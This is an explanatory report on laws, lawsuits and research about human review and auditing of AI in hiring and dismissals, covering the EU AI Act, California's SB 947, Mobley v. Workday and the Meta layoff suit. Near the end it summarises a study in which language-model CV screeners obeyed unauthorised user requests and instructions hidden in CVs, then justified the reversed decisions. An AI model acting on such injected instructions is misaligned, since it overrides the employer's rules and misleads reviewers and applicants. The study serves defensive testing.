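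Together the two articles cover more than SB 947 does. If the warehouse's reviewer could see only a score and had no power to cancel a dismissal, both the vendor and the employer might have violated the Act. But the Act generally does not require the reviewer to examine each decision. A trained manager could oversee a system that rejects thousands of applicants automatically, if the employer also complied with the GDPR.

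The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself, since a warning about discrimination made no visible difference in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

Workers should also learn more than they would under SB 947. The employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace, and must tell applicants and workers that it uses the system in decisions about them. Under Article 86, someone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. National authorities can fine an employer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching its duties under Article 26.

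An employer cannot easily avoid the Act by having a person make the final decision. The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as those that only perform a preparatory task. But the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people by automatically evaluating them using personal data. Software that scores applicants or predicts a worker's performance normally profiles people, so it remains high-risk even if a person makes the decision.

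### Decisions that a human must take

The EU's Platform Work Directive contains the strongest rule, but it protects only people who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does the worker equivalent harm. Unlike SB 947, the rule covers self-employed people as well as employees.

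The directive also requires a platform to have enough staff to oversee its systems, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise punish them for overriding a decision. At least every two years, it must evaluate the effect on workers of decisions that its systems make or support, and it must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must change the system or stop using it where necessary.

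A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person. If the platform suspends her account or refuses to pay her, it must give written reasons. She can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise and reasoned reply. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, compensate her.

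These provisions would have helped the Uber drivers in Amsterdam, who had to argue in court about whether the company's review was real. They would have been entitled to reasons from the start and could have asked for a second look within weeks. However, the directive does not specify how long the human reviewer must spend on a case or what evidence she must examine, so a platform could still give her recommendations that she almost always accepts.

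Most platform workers cannot yet rely on these rights. An EU directive generally binds private companies only through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026. Only three or four of the 27 met that deadline.

### How "solely" and "primarily" narrow the duty

An employer can often avoid a duty by changing how much it claims to rely on software. To do this under the GDPR, it must show that a person had a real influence on the decision. Under SB 947, any real human contribution may be enough to escape the ban on relying "solely" on a system. The duty to corroborate depends on whether the employer relied "primarily" on the system, a word the law does not define. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts that the courts will have to define it.

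Suppose the warehouse decides whom to dismiss by combining a productivity score from its software, a supervisor's rating, and an attendance record that a clerk compiles by hand. The table shows how the result could depend on which definition a court chose.

| Weight of software, supervisor and attendance | If "primarily" means more than half | If "primarily" means more than any other factor |
|---|---|---|
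| 60%, 20%, 20% | The employer must corroborate | The employer must corroborate |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | No duty | The employer must corroborate |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | No duty | No duty |

As under New York's law, official weights can mislead when the human ratings barely differ between workers. A court could look at how the employer made past decisions instead of accepting its formula, but it would need records of many cases, which an individual worker is unlikely to have.

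The notice requirement gives the employer another reason to deny that it relied primarily on software. An employer that did rely primarily on software has to admit this to the employee in writing when it dismisses her, which is when she is most likely to look for a lawyer. If the employer claims that the system was only one factor among several, it owes her neither the notice nor a description of her data.

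The employer's burden of proof should discourage false claims, but it applies only once someone has shown that the employer used a system. SB 947 does not require advance notice, and the employee receives notice afterwards only if the employer admits that it relied primarily on software. California's privacy rules also require no advance notice if a reviewer meets their test of human involvement. A worker could therefore lose her job partly because of a score and never learn that the score existed.

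Employers can also avoid SB 947 by making a different kind of decision. The law doesn't cover hiring, and it doesn't mention pay or schedules. If the warehouse gave a low-scoring worker fewer shifts, she might lose much of her income, but the warehouse could argue that this was ordinary scheduling and not discipline. Separate state rules against discrimination have applied to automated systems in employment since October 2025 (CDF Labor Law, 2026). They may help her if the system disadvantaged a protected group, but not if it only misread her data.

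Lawmakers have a reason to set some threshold, because reviewers who had to corroborate every output that played any part in managing staff would face so many trivial cases that they might approve the serious ones without looking. The Platform Work Directive avoids much of this problem by requiring a human based on how serious the decision is, not how much the software contributed to it. Under such a rule, a person at the warehouse would have to decide every dismissal, whether the score counted for 60% or 30%.

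## Who is liable when an audited or approved decision is wrong?

The employer is usually liable. US anti-discrimination law generally holds employers responsible for the selection methods they use, including those they buy from a vendor. But a rejected applicant or dismissed worker has to prove what went wrong, and several companies and people may each have controlled part of the process.

### How blame moves along the chain

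Suppose the imagined bank rejects a good applicant because its software undervalued her foreign degree. Five parties may have contributed to the mistake, and each could blame another.

| Party | What it controls | Whom it can blame |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The training of the language model | The vendor, for using a general model to judge applicants |
| Vendor | The recruitment software and its default settings | The bank, for its cut-off and its final decision |
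| Employer | The choice of software, the cut-off and the time for review | The vendor, for keeping the software's workings secret, or the auditor, for missing the fault |
| Manager | Whether to accept the output in one case | The employer, for giving her too little time or information |
| Auditor | The tests and the report | The vendor or employer, for supplying poor data or changing the system later |

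All these excuses may be partly true. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* explains that employers often receive only a high-level summary of the software they are legally responsible for, while vendors see little of how it performs with a particular employer's applicants. New York's bias audit law places its duties on employers, and a vendor can cite trade secrets and decline to take part in an audit. Job sites such as LinkedIn and Indeed may also hold data that an auditor needs, but they don't have to share it.

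The bank may be unable to find out why its process rejects people with foreign degrees, but it can count how many it rejects. The paper therefore goes too far in arguing that nobody could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated. The employer's ability to count these rejections is a good reason to hold it responsible first and let it pursue the vendor afterwards.

The auditor faces less legal risk from the applicant than from anyone else, because its contract is normally with the vendor or employer and the applicant may never learn its name.

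### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, one of the two researchers who coined the phrase "liability sponge", also coined "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failure absorbs the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

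One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. They reduced the flow of cooling water, which made the accident worse. Many accounts blamed the operators, although the design of the control room had misled them.

Similarly, a recruiter with 36 seconds for each file cannot catch most mistakes, but her name is on the rejections. She is unlikely to pay damages, because most US federal appeals courts do not let people sue individual managers under the main employment discrimination laws. Claims over family and medical leave can be an exception. She is more likely to face blame inside the company, where her employer may discipline her and keep the software.

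There is still a good argument for naming the person who approved a decision. A worker can ask a manager what she read and why she agreed, and in a lawsuit a lawyer can ask her the same questions under oath. Employers are generally liable for what their managers do at work, so naming a manager doesn't let the employer escape liability. The employer also has a reason to give her enough time and information, because a manager who admits she never opened the file will be a poor witness. This only works if someone has the power to make her answer.

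### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is suing Workday, a large software vendor, rather than the employers that turned him down. He is Black, is over 40 and has a disability. After losing an IT job around 2017, he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform, and every application failed. In Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, he recalls that one rejection arrived in the middle of the night on a weekend, which made him think no human had read his application.

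The hour of the rejection email suggests automation, but it is not evidence of discrimination. An employer might send its emails overnight, or automatically reject anyone without a required licence.

Mobley sued Workday in a federal court in California in February 2023. If he had sued the employers instead, he would have needed a separate case against each one, and each could have replied that it had rejected only one applicant. Suing Workday let him challenge the software they all used. But Workday was not hiring for any of these jobs, so he first had to show that laws written for employers could apply to it.

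US discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, but let Mobley argue that Workday was an agent. She reasoned that rejecting applicants is traditionally the employer's job, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated it to Workday's software. The maker of a spreadsheet would not become an agent just because an employer used it to sort applicants, since the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision.

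In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that includes only applicants aged 40 and over who choose to join. Four other applicants have joined Mobley as plaintiffs. One of them, Jill Hughes, says some employers rejected her for lacking minimum qualifications that she did have, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

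On 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of the latest version of the lawsuit, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). She allowed a disability claim alleging that the software relied on "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which illness can cause. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

Lin also let the plaintiffs sue under California's discrimination law, although many of them live elsewhere and applied for jobs outside the state. They allege that Workday designed, trained and ran its screening tools from its California headquarters, and the court found this enough for now, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. If that view holds, a vendor based in California could face California law over an application to a Texas employer for a job in Texas.

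These rulings only decide what the plaintiffs may try to prove. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case at this stage, the judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and considers whether they would amount to a violation. As of the June 2026 order, no court had found that Workday's tools discriminate or that Workday had acted as an agent.

Workday denies the allegations. It told ITPro that its customers keep "full control" of hiring, that human oversight is central to its tools, and that it rigorously tests them for harm to protected groups. It also says the tools consider only job qualifications. That would not rule out disparate impact, because a neutral measure such as continuous employment can put disabled applicants at a disadvantage.

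The claim about human control may matter more. It would be harder to show that employers had delegated the decision to Workday if recruiters read the files and reached their own conclusions. Recruiters who accepted almost every recommendation would have exercised little real control. Workday's customers may hold much of the evidence, and recruiters' behavior may have varied widely between companies.

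A victory for Mobley would not free employers from liability, because an agent's liability comes on top of the employer's. Since October 2025, California's civil rights rules have defined an agent to include a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf, even if it uses an automated system.

### The Meta layoffs

Mobley concerns whether a vendor can be liable. In a lawsuit against Meta, which allegedly used its own tools, the parties dispute whether AI influenced the decision.

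In April 2026 Meta announced it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce. Twenty-six of the employees it had selected for layoffs sued anonymously on 13 July. The case appears to be the first against a major US company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. judge won’t block Meta from laying off workers*.

The plaintiffs allege that Meta combined several internal systems to score and rank staff. As Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, describes the complaint, they included:

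- Metamate, an assistant that uses a large language model;
- "second brain" agents, trained on employees' own messages and documents;
- productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, screen content, emails and browsing;
- dashboards that tracked how much each employee used AI;
- AI-assisted performance reviews.

All 26 workers suing Meta had taken protected leave. CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* reports that they include eight women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave and four men who had taken parental leave. One woman says she learned two days before giving birth that she would lose her job, according to Outlook Business' *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs*.

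Holland & Hart's *When Neutral AI Metrics Aren't* describes a plaintiff who says her score for adopting AI fell because the system treated her absence as a gap, in effect counting it as zero. Suppose an employee scores 80 points a month and then takes three months of leave in a six-month period. Her average is 40 if the system counts those months as zero and 80 if it leaves them out.

The 26 accounts cannot establish that Meta targeted people on leave, because any cut of 8,000 jobs would affect some of them. The plaintiffs do not have Meta's actual figures, but suppose 4,000 of its roughly 80,000 employees had recently taken leave. If leave played no part, a 10% cut would remove about 400 of them. If Meta had instead cut 800 of them, then 20% of that group would have lost their jobs, compared with 9.5% of everyone else, which would be strong evidence of a pattern.

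Meta says the claims "lack merit" and that its decisions "were and are made by people, not AI". It gave the court a declaration from Linh Doan, a human resources director. According to Sellers, Doan stated that business leaders chose whom to lay off using documented, neutral criteria, including past performance ratings, tenure, location and skills. She also stated that AI made none of the selections and that Meta selected none of the plaintiffs because of leave or disability.

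Meta's business leaders may have made every layoff decision themselves and still relied on performance ratings that had fallen because employees took leave. The plaintiffs say AI tools influenced those ratings. Meta denies using employees' AI usage in performance reviews or to decide whom to lay off, according to The Standard's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026). Human approval is thus Meta's main defence and what the plaintiffs most need to examine. They would have to find out what each leader saw, where the ratings came from and whether anyone had corrected them for leave.

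Meta could have broken the law even if people made all the decisions. US law prohibits employers from counting protected family or medical leave against a worker, whether a manager or a program does it. Meta's answer would defeat the claim that software selected the plaintiffs, but it would not by itself show that the managers used fair information.

The plaintiffs asked Judge William Orrick to stop Meta from completing their layoffs while private arbitrators considered their claims. He refused on 17 July, finding that they had raised "serious questions" but had not shown they were likely to win. They could not contradict Meta's account because, as he put it, "they were not in the rooms where it happened." They had also lost access to Meta's systems on 20 May, nearly two months before they sued. Their lawyers have publicly asked current and former Meta employees to come forward with information.

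Orrick also held that most of the harm was not irreparable, because an arbitrator could later award money for lost pay, insurance and shares. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers had argued that there was "no do-over" for time with a new baby. The judge was more concerned about four plaintiffs on Meta-sponsored visas, who might have only 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. According to Outlook Business, he ordered Meta to explain by 23 July why it had selected each of them. Meta had described its criteria in general terms, but now had to explain four individual decisions to a judge with power over the result.

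At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to win a longer-lasting order to preserve their jobs. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that the evidence so far had not persuaded him that they would probably succeed. He thought their claims were better suited to arbitration, where they could pursue their request for an independent audit of the layoffs. He was addressing temporary relief and did not decide whether Meta had discriminated.

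In arbitration, each employee must bring an individual case, and the proceedings are confidential. If one employee's audit reveals a faulty score, the other 25 may never learn of it. Christine Webber, who represents workers but is not involved in the case, said in a Reuters report republished by The Standard that a worker who proved a system discriminatory would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees". Workday has no arbitration agreements with people who apply for jobs at its customers, which is one reason the case against it is in open court.

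### When an audit becomes evidence

An audit done before the layoffs might have helped either side. Under California's civil rights rules for automated systems, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defence. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. The rules do not require testing or guarantee immunity to employers that do it. They do require employers to keep data from these systems for four years, and a worker's lawyers can examine that data.

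An employer that tests its software and fixes the faults can cite this in its defence. If it avoids testing so that it can claim ignorance, the other side can use that against it. But an employer that finds a problem and does nothing may be worse off in court than if it had never tested.

How much an audit matters depends on what each side must prove. A disparate impact case under federal law has up to three stages. The table uses the bank example with invented results.

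| What someone must prove | Who must prove it | What an audit might contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The practice disadvantages a protected group | The applicant | An impact ratio of 0.61 at the bank's real cut-off |
| The practice is job-related and necessary for the business | The employer | Evidence that high scorers perform better in the job |
| An equally effective method would do less harm, and the employer refuses to adopt it | The applicant | A test in which another version was just as accurate and had a ratio of 0.85 |

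The bank can lose even if it intended none of this. A careful audit could save the applicant much of the work, because it might contain both the evidence of harm and the alternative that the bank turned down. A basic New York audit would help her only at the first stage, since it need not examine job performance or compare versions of the tool.

Correcting results after an audit can also create legal risk. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better than Black and Hispanic ones. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. The Court did not stop employers from considering, before they give a test, how to make it fair to every group. Employers therefore have a reason to audit early, before any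 applicant has won or lost a place.

Some employers try to keep an audit confidential by having their lawyers commission it. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. If the privilege covers the audit, the other side in a lawsuit cannot force the employer to hand over the report.

A court may reject this protection if the employer would have commissioned the audit anyway for ordinary business reasons. The protection also covers communications but not the underlying facts, so the applicant's own expert could calculate the selection rates from the bank's records. And an employer that cites a favourable audit in its defence generally cannot withhold the rest of the audit.

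New York's employers must publish a summary of the audit. But an employer could first have its lawyers arrange a private trial audit, and pay for the public one only once the results looked acceptable. Applicants would then not learn of the earlier results.

### Who pays, the vendor or the employer?

A contract can set out in advance who pays for a wrong decision. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's losses. A large vendor might require a bank that uses its software to pay for any discrimination claim that arises from it, including one caused by the vendor's own design. The vendor would then have less reason to find and fix the fault.

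Colorado's new AI law, SB 26-189, restricts such clauses from 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) explains that a clause is void if it protects a developer or an employer from liability for its own discrimination involving a covered system. This stops a vendor from passing its liability to a small employer, but it may also stop the employer from getting the vendor to promise to pay if the software leads the employer to discriminate.

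Colorado also makes the liability of developers and employers "several, not joint", so each pays only for its own share of the fault. Suppose a rejected applicant wins $100,000, with the vendor 70% responsible and the bank 30%. The vendor owes her $70,000 and the bank owes her $30,000. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, she may receive only $30,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full amount from the bank, which would then have to pursue the vendor for its share. A proposal for joint and several liability failed in a special legislative session in August 2025.

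This division is fairer to a bank that could not inspect the software, but it leaves the applicant with the risk that one company cannot pay. It also gives both companies more reason to dispute blame, since any share one avoids falls on the other. The vendor is liable only to the extent that the employer used the system as intended. Vendors must give employers documents that describe the system's intended uses and known limitations, and these documents are likely to become important evidence.

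An applicant cannot sue under SB 26-189. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and companies usually have 60 days to correct a violation before they face a penalty. The law preserves claims under existing discrimination laws, and following its rules on notices and human review is not a defence against those claims.

### The federal retreat

The Trump administration has ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, arguing that such liability undermines merit and treats any workforce imbalance as discrimination. The EEOC has since dropped cases it was pursuing for some workers. In 2024, under the previous administration, the agency had filed a brief supporting Mobley's argument that Workday could be liable.

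CBS News reports that workers can still sue on their own if the EEOC turns down their complaint, and that several states prohibit disparate impact under their own laws. California's rules forbid automated systems that produce disparate impact based on disability or sex, according to Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* (2026).

But for workers who have signed arbitration agreements, as most US workers have, private lawsuits are a poor replacement for EEOC enforcement. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that such an agreement does not bind the EEOC, which can take the employer to court and seek compensation for the worker. The EEOC can also demand records before it sues, while the Meta plaintiffs had almost no evidence when they asked a judge for help. If the EEOC declines to bring disparate impact cases, workers bound by arbitration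 lose the federal agency best placed to test in public whether people really made the decision.

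## What makes audits and human review more effective?

Human reviewers let many of a system's mistakes through, and most audits cover only the software. Researchers have proposed remedies for both problems but have tested few of them on recruiters or managers at work. The best evidence concerns remedies that make reviewers think before they accept the software's answer.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

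Reviewers who see a score first may let it influence how they judge the whole file, which psychologists call anchoring. An employer can guard against this by having reviewers record their own view before the software shows its recommendation. A difference between the two then gives them a reason to look at the file again.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea on 199 members of the public in the United States. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had no AI, and some saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient.

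| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that slowed people down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Slowing people down more than tripled their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Across all questions, slowing people down barely changed their accuracy, apparently because they also rejected some good advice. The averages imply that they were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw its suggestion immediately. An employer might accept that trade-off for dismissals, where a mistake could mean someone wrongly loses her job, but not for allocating shifts.

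The three slower designs did not clearly differ, so the experiment does not show that recording a judgement first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants also found these designs more complex. On the full task, which included choosing a good substitute, only people who enjoy demanding mental work improved significantly when the AI was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, cautions that too much friction can tire people and make their work worse.

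Recording a first judgement also reveals the software's influence. The experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) asked workers for an initial choice for this reason. If a recruiter sees the recommendation first and agrees with it, nobody can tell whether she would have reached the same view alone. If she first writes "interview" and changes it to "reject" after seeing a low score, her employer can examine the cases where she changed her mind.

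This is harder to arrange for dismissals. If the warehouse's system sends only flagged workers to a reviewer, she knows its recommendation before she opens the file. To hide it, the employer would have to mix in files on workers the system had not flagged. Reviewing 100 such files in addition to the 500 flagged ones would take another 50 hours at 30 minutes each.

### Explanations that reviewers can check

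Reviewers may follow a wrong AI suggestion even when its explanation gives them a way to notice the mistake. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, it had missed the main source of carbohydrate, so participants could have noticed that a food plainly visible on the plate was not listed. Most people who were shown the explanation immediately still followed the wrong suggestion. Telling them when the AI was uncertain, and by how much, did not clearly help.

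Every group with an AI also had an explanation, so the experiment did not test whether people would have done better without one. But Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations increased people's reliance on an AI, even when it was wrong. People seemed to treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent and did not examine the content. Explanations have generally improved people's overall results, which can hide this overreliance if the AI is usually right.

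An explanation is more useful if the reviewer can check it against other evidence. The warehouse's reviewer can check "missed her targets in weeks 12 to 14" against the scanner logs for those weeks, but has nothing to check for "low predicted reliability". That second kind of explanation may only make the flag more persuasive. An employer that adds explanations without giving reviewers time to check them may increase trust in the system but not improve decisions.

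### Training, planted cases and written reasons

Training can teach reviewers what a system measures and where it tends to fail, but it is less effective against automation bias. According to Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, research suggests that training can reduce this bias but not eliminate it. In medical studies cited by Buçinca and colleagues, prompting doctors during diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching them about bias beforehand. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the EU's rules for requiring vendors to enable awareness of automation bias without adequately addressing its causes in system design and working conditions.

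An employer can test whether a trained reviewer catches mistakes by planting some. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The warehouse could add files for invented workers with known errors in their records, or old cases in which an appeal found that the system was wrong. A reviewer who knows that any file might be a test has a reason to read every one, and she can learn from the planted mistakes she missed.

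A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many mistakes a reviewer catches. If she catches 8 of 20 planted mistakes, her true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%. If she catches 40 of 100, the range narrows to between 30% and 50%, but the extra files take 50 hours to review. Planted cases must also resemble real ones, because a reviewer who catches absurd mistakes may still miss a small bias against older workers. She may also be more alert when she expects a test.

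Many organisations require a written reason only when a reviewer overrides the AI, which makes agreeing with it easier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a reason for agreeing too, and auditing a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping. In the earlier example, Reviewer A approved 462 dismissals, of which 30 were mistaken. If a colleague reinvestigated 46 of the 462 at random, she would find three mistakes on average. This would take 23 hours and could reveal a problem that the override rate does not show.

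A reviewer's written reasons are weak evidence of careful thought, because she can paste "I have considered all the evidence" into every file or have a language model write something more convincing. An employer would do better to ask what she checked outside the system's output and what she found. A colleague can verify an answer such as "phoned the supervisor, who confirmed the scanner was working."

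### Workload and a second reviewer

Reviewers need enough time for each case, whatever interface they use. If the warehouse decides that a dismissal needs 30 minutes of review, one person can review at most 16 in an eight-hour day, and fewer if she takes breaks or has to wait for a supervisor to call back. When there are more cases than that, the employer can hire another reviewer, delay decisions or flag fewer workers. The worst choice is to shorten each review to keep up, because reviews would then be least careful in the busiest weeks.

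A second reviewer may notice mistakes the first missed, but how much this helps depends on whose view prevails when they disagree. Reviewer A caught 20 of the 50 mistaken flags and wrongly overrode 18 of the 450 correct ones. The table is based on the assumption that every reviewer is as accurate as A and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| Rule | Mistaken flags overridden | Sound flags overridden | Time |
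|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20 | 18 | 250 hours |
| Either of two can override | 32 | 35 | 500 hours |
| Both of two must agree to override | 8 | 1 | 500 hours |
| A majority of three decides | 18 | 2 | 750 hours |

The second rule protects workers best, but it doubles the cost and overrides almost twice as many sound flags. The third rule leaves 42 mistaken dismissals, compared with 30 for one reviewer, even though it looks stricter because two people examine each case. A majority of three makes the fewest mistakes in total but catches slightly fewer of the mistaken dismissals than one reviewer.

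Two reviewers of the same decision are seldom independent. If they see the same score and the same incomplete record, they will tend to miss the same mistakes. The second reviewer may also defer to the first. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. The second reviewer should therefore record a view before seeing either the score or the first reviewer's decision. To save time, an employer could use a second reviewer only for dismissals and for cases in which the first reviewer's view changed after seeing the system's output.

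### Testing the software and its reviewers together

Software can do well in an audit and its reviewers can do well in a test, yet the two together can still treat people unfairly. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and applicants get an interview only if both the software and a recruiter choose them.

| | Men chosen | Women chosen | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the system, working alone | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
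| By the recruiter, working alone | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| By both | 54 | 36 | 0.67 |

Neither the system nor the recruiter favours men, but together they disadvantage women. Most of the men have conventional careers, which the system and the recruiter assess similarly. More of the women have taken career breaks. The system gives weight to their latest training and the recruiter to their earlier experience, so each rejects many women the other would have interviewed. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* makes the same point about software components that pass when tested separately but discriminate when combined.

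People may also use a score differently for different groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which a score did not make participants' decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

A joint test would give the same cases to the system alone, to reviewers alone and to reviewers using the system. The reviewers should be the people who will do the job, working with the same screen, cut-off and time limit they will have in practice. Some of the system's outputs should contain known mistakes, so that the auditor can count how many the reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change. The auditor should then calculate impact ratios from the final decisions. If 20 recruiters each spent three minutes on each of 40 applications, the review would take 40 hours for each of the two arrangements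 that involve people.

Tests that evaluate usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together, with the employer's own staff, seem to be rare. None of the 40 works on recruitment that Zhao and Wei coded evaluated all four together.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) studies the software half of this problem in detail. The researchers wrote 210 artificial CVs for 14 jobs in India, removing required qualifications from some and adding desirable ones to others. Four language models then judged the CVs in six ways: a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two CVs and a ranking of four.

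The form of the question greatly affected the result. Scores out of 100 responded most reliably to changes in qualifications, but the same score meant different things in different models. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off best matching each model's own yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B.

The choice of cut-off score could determine whether an applicant is shortlisted. For one software job, MiniMax-M3 gave an average score of 72.0 to a CV with every required qualification and 59.5 after the researchers removed three of them. Both versions would pass a cut-off of 53. But if an employer switched to MiniMax-M3 from a model with a cut-off of 73 and kept that cut-off, even the fully qualified applicant would usually fail. When the researchers asked for a yes or no instead of a score, the model shortlisted both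 versions every time.

When asked to compare two CVs, all four models chose the stronger one more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. The checklists were also unreliable, since the models detected missing required qualifications at rates from 26% to 87%. A reviewer might reasonably take a ticked box as proof that somebody had found the qualification.

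Roy and colleagues also tested who could change the outcome. When a user without permission asked the models to waive a requirement and shortlist an applicant, the models complied about 65% of the time if their instructions did not restrict such requests. Explicit permission rules reduced the rate to 6%, and marking off the user's text reduced it further. Instructions hidden in a CV were harder to stop. Marking off the CV's text greatly reduced the problem in two models but did not prevent it in Nemotron-3-Ultra.

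The most worrying result for human reviewers is that in all 93 cases where an improper request reversed a decision, the model's stated justification also gained a new fault. In one case, the model first said the applicant did not meet a requirement, then said the applicant did. A recruiter who read only the second explanation would find a plausible case for the wrong decision, so she needs the original CV as well.

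The study did not examine how recruiters use these outputs, and artificial CVs are tidier than real ones, so it cannot show that any of these systems are ready for use with human approval. It does give employers a good reason to test the exact combination of model, instructions, screen and cut-off they plan to use. Roy and colleagues point out that changing any part of this combination can undermine an earlier decision to deploy it.

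An employer can keep a set of test cases and, with little effort, rerun the software on them after each update. It needs to repeat the tests with human reviewers only if the scores shift, the screen changes, the reviewers start behaving differently or new staff join.

Overrides and appeals can supply new test cases. If 12 workers win appeals because a scanner lost its connection, the employer should repair the scanner data and check everyone else the fault affected. But overrides can also be wrong, as the managers who overruled a useful job test show. Someone should investigate whether the reviewer was right before the employer retrains its system on an override, because retraining on every override could build recruiters' prejudices into the software.

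### Making the organisation prove its case

Green's proposal would make these tests a condition of using a system. He starts from the presumption that human oversight will not work, and puts the burden on the organisation to show that it does. A government agency would have to go through roughly these steps:

1. Rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the software is.
2. Assess how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.
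3. Test whether people can oversee it, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use it.
4. Plan how to monitor the staff afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.
5. Publish the case for the system and obtain approval from the public or an elected body.

Green's second step would set the role of software by how much judgement a workplace decision needs. Checking whether applicants hold a required licence needs little, so reliable software could do most of it. For decisions that need much more, such as whether to dismiss someone after a family crisis, Green would keep people in charge and add an algorithm only if rigorous research showed that it improved their decisions. He would leave an untrustworthy algorithm out of such decisions altogether.

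None of the 41 policies he reviewed required the third step. His proposal would also change who has to answer for a failure. If a manager approved a wrongful dismissal, her employer would have to explain why it had expected her to catch the mistake, and could not simply blame her.

A private employer has no electorate to approve its plans, so a regulator, union or works council would have to take that role. Small employers might struggle to pay for the experiments. Vendors could spread the cost across customers by testing each product once, although the results might not apply to an employer whose reviewers have less time or experience. Reviewers can also perform better in a laboratory test than at work because they know that someone is watching them.

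The legal scholar Johann Laux sees much merit in Green's demand for evidence, but points out that meeting it requires an agreed standard of success. People can easily agree that an aircraft should not crash, but they may disagree about whether a hiring process should equalise selection rates or error rates. A test cannot settle that disagreement.

Laux's own proposal, "institutionalised distrust", applies an idea from democratic theory to the people who oversee AI. Citizens can trust a democracy partly because it does not rely on its officials being good: it has elections, courts and a separation of powers. Similarly, an organisation should assume that its reviewers and auditors may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and design their roles accordingly. Laux derives six principles from this:

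- Overseers should justify their role with evidence of competence.
- They should serve for limited periods, so that auditors do not depend on repeat business from one client.
- Groups should take some decisions, to dilute individual bias and self-interest.
- No overseer should have unlimited power.
- Affected people should be able to appeal or go to court.
- The organisation should disclose how its oversight works and how well.

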